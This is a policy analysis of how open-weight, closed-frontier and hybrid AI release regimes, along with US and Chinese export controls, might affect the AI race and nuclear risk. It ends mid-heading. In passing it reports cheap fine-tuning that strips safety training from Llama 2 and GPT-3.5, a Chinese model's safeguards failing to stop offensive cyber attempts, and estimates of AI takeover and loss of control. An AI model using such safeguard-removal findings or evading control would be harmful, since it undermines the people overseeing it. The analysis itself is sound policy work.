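# Open weights, a closed frontier with export controls, or a mix: how each might change the AI race and the risk of nuclear war

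## The three release regimes and the outcomes being compared

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Its developer sets them by training, which means running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights until the output is good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. After training, the developer can either publish the weights or keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model.

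That decision now matters to foreign policy because AI plays a growing part in military and cyber power, and the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, are competing to build the best models. Some people want American developers to publish their weights, some want the best models kept at home behind export controls, and some would publish only the older ones. These policies might differ in their effects on the race between the two countries and on the risk of nuclear war. Little published work directly links the release of weights to nuclear risk, so most of that connection is inference.

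As of early December 2026, the strongest models available to the public are American and closed, while the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, first. The leading open-weight model in that comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is about three months behind. The comparison covers only public releases, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

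### Who can run, modify, monitor and withdraw a model

Open-weight release means publishing a model's trained weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes this from "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and the training process. It also stresses that release is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later.

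A closed frontier means developers keep their most capable models on their own servers. They may sell access to the public, restrict it to a few vetted partners, or use the models only in-house.

| | Published weights | Model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | The developer, and customers through its service |
| Who can modify it | Anyone who can run it and has the skill | The developer, and customers only as far as it allows |
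| Who can monitor its use | Nobody, beyond each user's own machines | The developer |
| Who can withdraw it | Nobody | The developer |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of downloadable models, drawn from Kapoor and colleagues (2024): broader access, easier customisation, local use, and the inability to withdraw access or to monitor or moderate use. Supporters of openness value the first three, and critics fear the last two. All five arise because the copy is on someone else's machine, so a developer who publishes the weights cannot later withdraw access to them.

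According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can limit how fast a customer uses a model, notice odd activity, investigate abuse, cut someone off, update the safeguards or shut the model down, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The safeguards inside the model are weak protection by themselves. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an earlier open-weight model, for under $200 of computing.

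The largest models are harder to exploit. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining them takes a lot of hardware and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. This offers little protection in a contest between states, because rival governments and large foreign companies are the kind of actors that have both.

A hybrid regime publishes the weights of older or weaker models (the table's left column) and keeps the newest closed (the right column). The rule for moving a model from closed to open can depend on age or on safety. Under an age rule, the developer publishes the weights a fixed time after the model's first deployment, called the release lag. With a lag of twelve months, today's new model becomes public in a year, however dangerous it turns out to be. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated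 safety and context, and Toh and Jain would allow open weights for deliberately limited educational models but never for frontier models. Under a safety rule, some models might stay closed permanently. People who favour a mix can therefore disagree about which models a rival could download, and when.

### Four things an export control can restrict

Export controls are government limits on what foreigners may obtain. In AI, they can apply to chips, chipmaking tools, model weights, or the use of a model that stays on its developer's servers.

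Few companies design good chips for training and running AI models. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, three US firms, Nvidia, Google and Amazon, accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The United States has tightened its limits on chip sales to China in stages since October 2022, but for most of that time a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a third country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) analyses a November 2026 rule that now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to firms headquartered in China. According to the official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers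 from using remote computing to get round the existing limits.

Controls on chip-making tools work more slowly, because they limit the chips a country can make for itself in later years. They also need allies, since the United States, Europe and Japan together create 89 percent of the value in this equipment, according to American Action Forum. The most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits US and allied controls with keeping these machines out of China entirely. Chinese chipmakers have continued to acquire and adapt an older generation of machines.

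American policy on model weights has moved towards fewer limits. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export control on certain model weights, the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the November 2026 rule removed the category. The leading American models are therefore closed by their developers' choice, since no export category for weights requires it. Such a control could cover only weights that are still private.

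The newest target of export controls is access to hosted models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the US traditionally treated offering software for download abroad as an export, but not letting a foreigner use it on a US server without receiving any code. The Commerce Department departed from this position in June 2026, when it required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department reversed it on 30 June.

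Publishing a model's weights makes any control on those weights or on access to that model ineffective, but it doesn't affect controls on chips and tools. A government could therefore encourage open weights while refusing to sell chips to its rival, or leave the frontier closed and sell chips freely. Closed weights and export controls are separate choices, though people often debate them as one package.

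### Companies, governments and everyone else

Each company decides how to release its own models, for its own reasons. For example, Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. The American Enterprise Institute blames export controls for leaving Chinese developers without enough computing capacity to serve the world. A plausible inference is that American chip controls give Chinese companies a reason to publish, in which case the closed American policy helps to produce China's open one.

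A government can license, forbid, subsidise or buy models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants Washington to commit tens of billions of dollars to American open-weight models that meet set standards of safety and performance, and to prefer such models in some government purchasing. A government may also care whether a rival's army gets a model, or whether other countries come to depend on the rival's technology, while a company may have no financial reason to share either concern. Beijing's choices matter at least as much as Washington's because, as Hedlin notes, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If China decided to stop publishing them, the rest of the world would lose much of what it can download.

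Each company has its own release regime, so a country can have several at once. In December 2026, Anthropic keeps its weights private while Amazon publishes those of Ergo, a weaker model. The United States as a whole looks rather like a hybrid regime, though no rule establishes one.

Among other countries, the Netherlands and Japan make chip-making tools, Malaysia and Singapore are among the places that the November rule singles out over the diversion of chips, and many more use whichever models are cheap and good enough. Non-state users, from university laboratories to criminal groups, seldom train large models themselves, so a published model may give them a capability they would otherwise lack.

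### Race intensity and nuclear risk

Race intensity is how much safety work competitors give up, and how much more they spend, to finish sooner. Nobody can measure it directly, but it has observable signs.

Spending is the easiest measure to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024 and cites pledges of $500 billion over four years for OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure project. Such sums are hard to interpret, since a company that expected plenty of paying customers would build data centres even if it had no rivals. Time spent on testing is more relevant but harder to observe, because outsiders see when a model is released but rarely learn when its training ended.

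Secrecy is another sign of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. That judgement dates from October, a month before the United States extended its chip controls to rented computing. A closed frontier withholds its weights by design, so counting withheld weights as evidence of racing would make the closed regime look like the fiercer race before anyone had checked whether its developers were skimping on safety. Secrecy beyond the weights is better evidence, such as hidden models, unpublished test results, or advice to AI leaders not to travel to the rival country, which Reuters has reported in China.

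Nuclear risk is the chance that some state uses a nuclear weapon, on purpose or by mistake. AI might raise it through escalation after a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme, through a state's fear that an enemy will soon be able to find and destroy its nuclear forces, through escalation of a conventional war, or through false warnings and rushed decisions in command systems.

The intensity of the AI race and the risk of nuclear war need not rise and fall together. Two countries could compete hard for customers without affecting each other's nuclear forces. Or one could pull so far ahead that the race ends, and the other, afraid of what comes next, could become more willing to risk using force.

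### The dispute over "arms race"

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. It finds that scholars tend to agree that "arms race", a label politicians and journalists often use, does not fit AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a type of weapon. They do accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could take place within the wider competition.

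"Technology race" is a common substitute. Hatz describes a model that Stafford and colleagues built from two older ideas. One is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself frighten its neighbours into doing the same. The other is the patent race, in which nobody knows how far away the finish is and the first to reach it gains an advantage. Barnhart prefers the Space Race as a comparison because prestige drove so much of it.

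A more radical objection is that China is not really racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. On this account, the strong version of the race story comes almost entirely from the West, and the real race to human-level AI is between companies that are mostly American. If so, changing what China can download might not affect the most intense competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that talk of a race is useful to opponents of regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle" developers with European-style rules.

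Still, a fiction can have real effects if governments believe it. The work that quotes the sceptical view also cites a news column reporting that President Biden's senior officials privately weighed every move by whether it would keep China from getting to AI first. One side's belief that it is in a race may be enough to draw in the other. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) makes the general point that the competition can be a security dilemma even if it is not an arms race. "Race" seems a fair word for competitors who hurry because they fear each other, but "arms race" implies more than that, and looks wrong for AI as a whole.

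### Scenarios and forecasts

No two nuclear powers have competed over technology in quite this way before, so arguments about where the competition leads often use scenarios, which trace what would follow from certain assumptions. For example, if American developers publish their weights six months after deployment and Chinese developers are only four months behind, the weights would arrive too late to help the leading Chinese developers much, but would still reach countries and groups that have no comparable model.

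A forecast gives a probability to an event, such as a 10 percent chance that a Chinese model leads the rankings at the end of 2027. Readers can check how good a forecaster's probabilities are by comparing many forecasts with what happened. To judge a scenario, they need to ask whether its ending follows from its assumptions and how likely those assumptions are.

The arithmetic is hard on long stories. If a scenario needs four independent assumptions and each has a 70 percent chance of being true, all four hold with a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Every extra detail makes the story more vivid and, if anything, less likely. But a doubtful scenario does not make its ending equally doubtful, because other assumptions may lead to the same place. For nuclear war the full sum would be

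P(war) = Σ P(assumptions) × P(war | assumptions),

taken over every set of assumptions that might hold. A single scenario, however carefully somebody builds it, informs only one of the terms P(war | assumptions).

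## The case for open-weight release

Supporters of open weights think powerful AI is safer in many hands than in a few. Their case suggests a hopeful scenario for the race between the United States and China. If every country can download a model nearly as good as the best one, a country loses little by finishing second, outsiders can check what the models do, and nobody can dominate the rest by owning the only good one. No state then fears exclusion, so none has a reason to attack a rival's AI programme. Published sources argue for the early steps at some length, but the last step, that wide access leads to peace, is almost entirely inference.

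### A smaller prize for finishing first

Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, and coming second is worth 20 if the winner keeps its model to itself. The country then stands to gain 80 by coming first instead of second. If the winner releases its model's weights, second place might be worth 90, which leaves only 10 to gain. With less to gain from winning, a government or company might become less willing to give up safety work for speed.

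Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* comes closest to making this argument about states. It suggests that the stakes of frontier competition could fall for many countries where open models and fast followers stay competitive. By this it mainly means middle powers that want an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. Those countries were never likely to win the race, and the United States and China might compete just as hard as before.

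The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a rule forcing everyone to share new ideas could reduce spending on research, because companies invest partly to profit from being the only one to have them. He treats this as a possible cost of openness, but someone who wants a calmer race could count it as a benefit.

But Bostrom's main worry is that sharing code and research would bring competitors closer together around the time advanced AI arrives, so a developer that paused for safety might lose the race. Openness could reduce what the winner gains while also making each week of delay matter more, and telling which effect is larger requires a model of the race. Publishing weights may narrow the gap less than sharing the code and ideas Bostrom had in mind, because weights let a rival use the current model but give it less help in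 building the next one.

### Outsiders who can look inside

By mid-2025, American companies were in the habit of releasing open weights only for models weaker than their best closed ones. OpenAI, for example, released the open-weight GPT-OSS two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Ben Brooks objects to this practice in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that open weights let auditors and regulators look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to plant backdoors in code. They also let users keep sensitive data on their own machines instead of trusting the promises of a hosted model's developer.

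Inspection might ease fears between rivals too, though this is inference. A government that doesn't know what a rival's AI can do may assume the worst, but it can download an open-weight model and test it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that American and British officials analysed leading Chinese models and rated their offensive cyber abilities significantly below those of the top American ones. A finding like that could calm a worried government, but it covers only released models, and the system that military planners fear most is probably one they have never seen.

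Hedlin argues that if the United States and China both had frontier open-weight models, their governments would find it easier to agree on safety standards, because each would be making a comparable commitment. If Washington proposed rules for open weights without having strong open models of its own, Beijing could see the proposal as an attempt to hobble Chinese companies. Hedlin compares sharing safeguards for open models to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. The comparison is a good argument for sharing safeguards but a weaker one for publishing the models, since publishing them also hands over the dangerous technology.

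### Power in few hands

Brooks also warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls open weights the only kind of AI that users can truly own. Bostrom agrees that openness may make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but finds its other possible political consequences more troubling.

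*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) applies the argument to countries. According to figures Gomes collects, only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the processors needed for AI. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, and China has about 15 percent. Most other countries cannot train a frontier model, so they realistically have to rent one or download one.

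Restricting access to models may make the world less safe. Gomes argues that people who cannot get a good model legitimately turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers or unapproved tools, where fewer auditors can see what they do. The evidence for this is fairly weak. US authorities dismantled a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but that shows only that some people evade export controls on chips. It is little evidence of what happens when developers withhold weights.

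Gomes has better evidence on tampering. Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own customisation service, using ten examples and less than 20 cents. Keeping weights private doesn't by itself prevent such tampering, although a host can at least close the service. Gomes would allow wide publication and build checks into the chips to verify what they were running. An international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's would oversee this.

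### From equal access to peace

Whether open weights would lower the risk of nuclear war depends on why states might attack. The usual explanation is that they fear a rival will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. If the rival's best model already runs on servers around the world, the model itself gives no such lead, and bombing the rival's data centres would not remove the copies. A preventive attack would then gain little, which would remove one way a nuclear war could start.

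This chain of reasoning extends arguments made for other purposes. Brooks writes about markets and regulation, Hedlin about safety standards, and Gomes about development and oversight. The Stanford passage discusses lower stakes but does not extend the argument to war.

One problem is that countries with the same model can still have unequal power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in May that China has 5 percent as much computing capacity as the United States. At that ratio, the United States could run about twenty times as many copies of the same model, or train its successor sooner. Gomes's figures imply a ratio of five to one, which is still enough to worry the weaker side.

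The scenario also requires developers to publish their best models promptly. Hedlin's plan would instead leave the leading American laboratories closed and have them sell open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs, so Beijing could still fear what those laboratories built next.

### China's open releases, and whether they will last

The best open models come from China, so any version of this scenario depends heavily on Beijing. The current run of releases began in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. Webster thinks R1 showed that China was not as far behind as most people, probably including many Chinese officials, had believed. Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have since published strong models too. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard that ranks models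 on building web pages. Moonshot released the weights eleven days after announcing the model.

Cheung and Wang attribute the policy mainly to China's shortage of computing power. China cannot match American data centres, so its companies publish their models and let developers everywhere improve them. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run such a model offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. IAPP adds that publishing shifts the cost of running the models to the countries that use them. Companies also have commercial reasons. A manager at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) said the firm has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there won't accept its hosted service.

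An engineer at the same company told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because few people have the hardware to run them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. That argument would no longer hold if China took the lead. Webster suggests that being behind also helps China because unexpected dangers will probably show up in American models first, which gives Chinese officials time to block a release. China may therefore release model weights partly because it is behind. If so, its record since 2025 is poor evidence of what it would do if it were ahead.

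In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for security and controllability, and closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster takes this to mean that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the discussions to worry about what the models can do in cyberattacks.

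China followed with a formal proposal on 16 October to control exports of 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The controls would target top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). They would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

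China proposes to leave hosted access alone and license some transfers of the technology, which is nearly the reverse of recent American practice. The United States restricted access to hosted models in June but never enforced its 2025 control on weights. The proposal's effect on open-weight releases depends largely on how the ministry would treat the first publication of a top model, which is not in the public domain until someone publishes it. The proposal did not stop releases immediately. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that a new Z.ai model became available for download while the draft was pending.

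Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the open releases, because the authorities already watch the domestic internet closely and the most capable models can require millions of dollars of hardware. A cyber disaster that others blamed on a Chinese model, or a demonstration that AI can help design a new pathogen, seems more likely to end the releases. Companies may also change their release policies on their own. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed earlier in 2026, then went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

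Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to settle on a tiered system. Under a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University, developers would only have to register basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive models would mostly stay unpublished. A tiered system seems the most plausible direction, given how much China gains from publishing ordinary models. But it would hold back the models that a rival might fear not having.

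### What third countries would depend on

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The next day, according to an article in Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Saif Khan predicts in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world will now prefer Chinese open weights to American frontier models, at least on the margin. Washington soon reversed the order, but foreign customers had seen that they could lose a hosted model overnight.

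Downloading a model avoids that danger. Sharma (2026) agrees in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a country can keep its copy for ever, but points out that it still needs the next release to keep up. The country may also come to depend on the cloud services, chips and trained engineers that support the model. In 2025, for instance, Malaysia's government announced a "sovereign AI" that was a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

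Sharma cites a precedent from telecommunications. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Sharma thinks dependence on Chinese AI is still shallow, since a ministry could retrain on an American model within months, but expects it to deepen if software and skills build up around Chinese models. Some in China hope for this. Cheung and Wang quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt open models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

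Open weights prevent exclusion only as long as somebody keeps publishing them, and October's draft controls raised the possibility that China might stop publishing its best models. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), called the controls a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models, with implications for AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it relies on. If China did stop, countries that had built on its models would keep what they had but slowly fall behind.

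The United States and China can also compete over which of them third countries depend on, and many American supporters of openness present the issue that way. Hedlin fears ceding the world market to China. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, want stronger support for American open models to counter the influence China hopes to gain. An industry letter of July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has the same goal in its title. These arguments for winning with open weights are in tension with the hope that open weights would calm the race, because a government that wants the world to build on its models has one more reason to hurry.

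### Misuse that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that criminals and terrorists can download them too. Brooks concedes that released weights may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when they have confident evidence of serious harm. In August 2025, Brooks believed that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages.

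That is harder to maintain a year later, at least for cyberattacks. Webster writes that Anthropic used its Mythos model to find long-standing flaws in widely used software, then limited access to organisations it trusted. The American and British analysis of Chinese models found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Open models without dangerous capabilities are much less controversial. Even Anthropic calls them a public good and says it has never advocated a ban.

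In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that publishing their weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody published them and the closed models had good safeguards against this use. Publication would add fewer deaths if closed models gave terrorists the same help.

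"In expectation" means an average over many possible years, most with no deaths and a few with millions. Greenblatt takes COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, as the model, and supposes that publication would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

Pandemics of that size alone would account for 100,000 only if the increase were about 0.33 points, so the estimate depends on that "somewhat more" or on the chance of something worse than COVID. It also depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are, which nobody knows. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain.

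Greenblatt values these deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are as large. But publishing them might also lower the risk of losing control of far more powerful AI later, and that benefit might outweigh the deaths. With the weights, researchers outside the companies can retrain a model freely and study its inner workings, and the public gets a better idea of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 percent of humanity.

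On those figures, even a small benefit would be enough. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open releases would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that total by one part in 16,000. The case depends mostly on whether open weights reduce the later risk at all. They might increase it, since they also help outsiders make AI more capable. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large models and worked mostly with small ones, which developers could publish without releasing their frontier models. Greenblatt thought researchers would use bigger models over time, but agreed that the effect was uncertain. The benefit would also be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

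Greenblatt therefore advises people worried about loss of control not to campaign against releases at this level, but declines to campaign for them. If developers removed virology from the training data, they might cut the risk of deaths by a factor of two or three. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of that risk until models can help with advanced weapons research.

Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can make AI research go about 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. Models that speed up AI research could also turn a small lead into a decisive one. Greenblatt's argument for tolerating open releases would therefore stop applying when being shut out of the frontier would be most frightening.

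## The case for a closed frontier with export controls

Ryan Greenblatt tolerates open weights only until models can greatly speed up AI research. Supporters of a closed frontier think that point is close enough to prepare for now. In the scenario they hope for, American developers keep their best models on their own servers while export controls limit China's supply of chips. The United States would then have time to make each new model safe before a rival catches up, terrorists would never get the most dangerous models, and governments would have only a few developers to monitor and negotiate with. Published sources cover the arguments about extra time and terrorists in some detail. The benefit of having few developers in the race, and any effect on the risk of nuclear war, are mostly inference.

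### Time for safety work

A developer six months ahead can spend up to six months on extra testing and still finish first, while one with no lead falls behind as soon as it pauses. The same could be true of countries. Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, attributes a version of this argument to Anthropic and to "tech hawks". They are concerned about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Models can't yet build their successors without human help, but they may be getting close. The hawks think the American lead in computing power matters most in the months before that happens, and that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. On this view, export controls allow the United States to be more cautious.

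A small lead might matter a great deal at that stage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace. They also think that anyone who ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. Thorough human review would help, but it would slow the machines to human speed, and a developer that fears losing the race is unlikely to accept that.

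Export controls don't make the leader use its lead to improve safety, though. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. By contrast, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A government that feels safely ahead may be less tempted to take such a large risk, but if it expects the first to automate AI research to win everything, it might use its lead to get there sooner.

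Chip controls may also leave fewer serious competitors, since training a frontier model takes so many chips. Three developers in two countries could probably reach an agreement and verify compliance more easily than thirty developers in ten countries, provided they were willing to make one.

### Keeping the most dangerous models from terrorists

A closed frontier could keep dangerous models from terrorists, and that benefit doesn't depend on whoever leads the AI race using their lead wisely. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group could do far worse with an AI that gave expert help with pathogens.

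Supporters of openness answer that defenders would have the same AI as attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers would gain more from it where the damage could be greatest. A new virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a treatment. The software that runs power grids and water plants may go unpatched for years, because the plant can't stop or the supplier has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues would still share any technology that mainly helps defenders, and they accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can withstand attacks better.

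They also say that AI may make such cyberattacks harder to trace, which raises the danger of escalation between great powers. If a government blamed a nuclear-armed rival for an attack by criminals, the crisis could become very serious. Keeping the tools from criminals would then reduce nuclear risk a little, although this conclusion is an inference.

Their remedies come from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because inspectors can count chips and because computing power largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. A seller would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with the declared inventory,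 using cameras that reveal tampering, and would check that owners had destroyed the chips they declared obsolete.

The chips could do some of the checking themselves. A chip can work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places. That is usually enough to identify the country, and the chip can switch off if it is in the wrong one. Chips could also require a new cryptographic permission at intervals, or connect only to chips on an approved list, so that a smuggler couldn't assemble a large cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to be imperfect but to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

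They want to protect the weights through staff vetting, tighter access and better defenses against hackers. They want hosted models to have filters against dangerous requests and checks on customers, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get help that an anonymous user could not. They aim these measures at terrorists and at insiders who might leak the weights for ideological reasons. They think stopping a superpower's spies is implausible, since it would take years and drive away foreign talent. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

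This case is narrower than the hawks'. It supports keeping the weights of an expert-level virology model off the internet, but doesn't require China to be behind. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject trying to make one state the only one with capable AI, and would encourage China to guard its own chips. Their precedent is the American programme that helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. Someone who wants a long American lead needs further arguments and much stronger security.

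### American controls from 2025 to the end of 2026

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers, capped the number of advanced chips that some could buy, and controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. It exempted open weights, so a company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to some foreign data centres but could have posted the same weights online without one. The exemption fits a general principle of export law, which excludes software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects that exclusion to the First Amendment's free-speech values.

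In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". According to Morrison Foerster, industry and allied governments had also protested against it, and the administration promised a replacement but did not fully define one. Chip policy then loosened. In January 2026 a new rule introduced case-by-case review of applications to sell chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China.

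The November 2026 rule took the opposite approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The rule requires licences for the chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, which avoids the question of whether renting out a computer is an export. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions.

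Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H200 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers customers far smaller than the leading laboratories. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between buildings.

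The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned companies there can avoid the requirement if the seller files certain reports. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

Officials wrote the rule because restricted chips were getting past the earlier controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, an early sign that the rule has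 some effect.

But enforcement has been slow. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department spent months stalling action against Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on its restricted list in late November.

On 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten its chip controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. As of early December, the United States has growing controls on chips but none on model weights as a class. It also has no standing control on access to hosted models, although it restricted access for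 eighteen days in June.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

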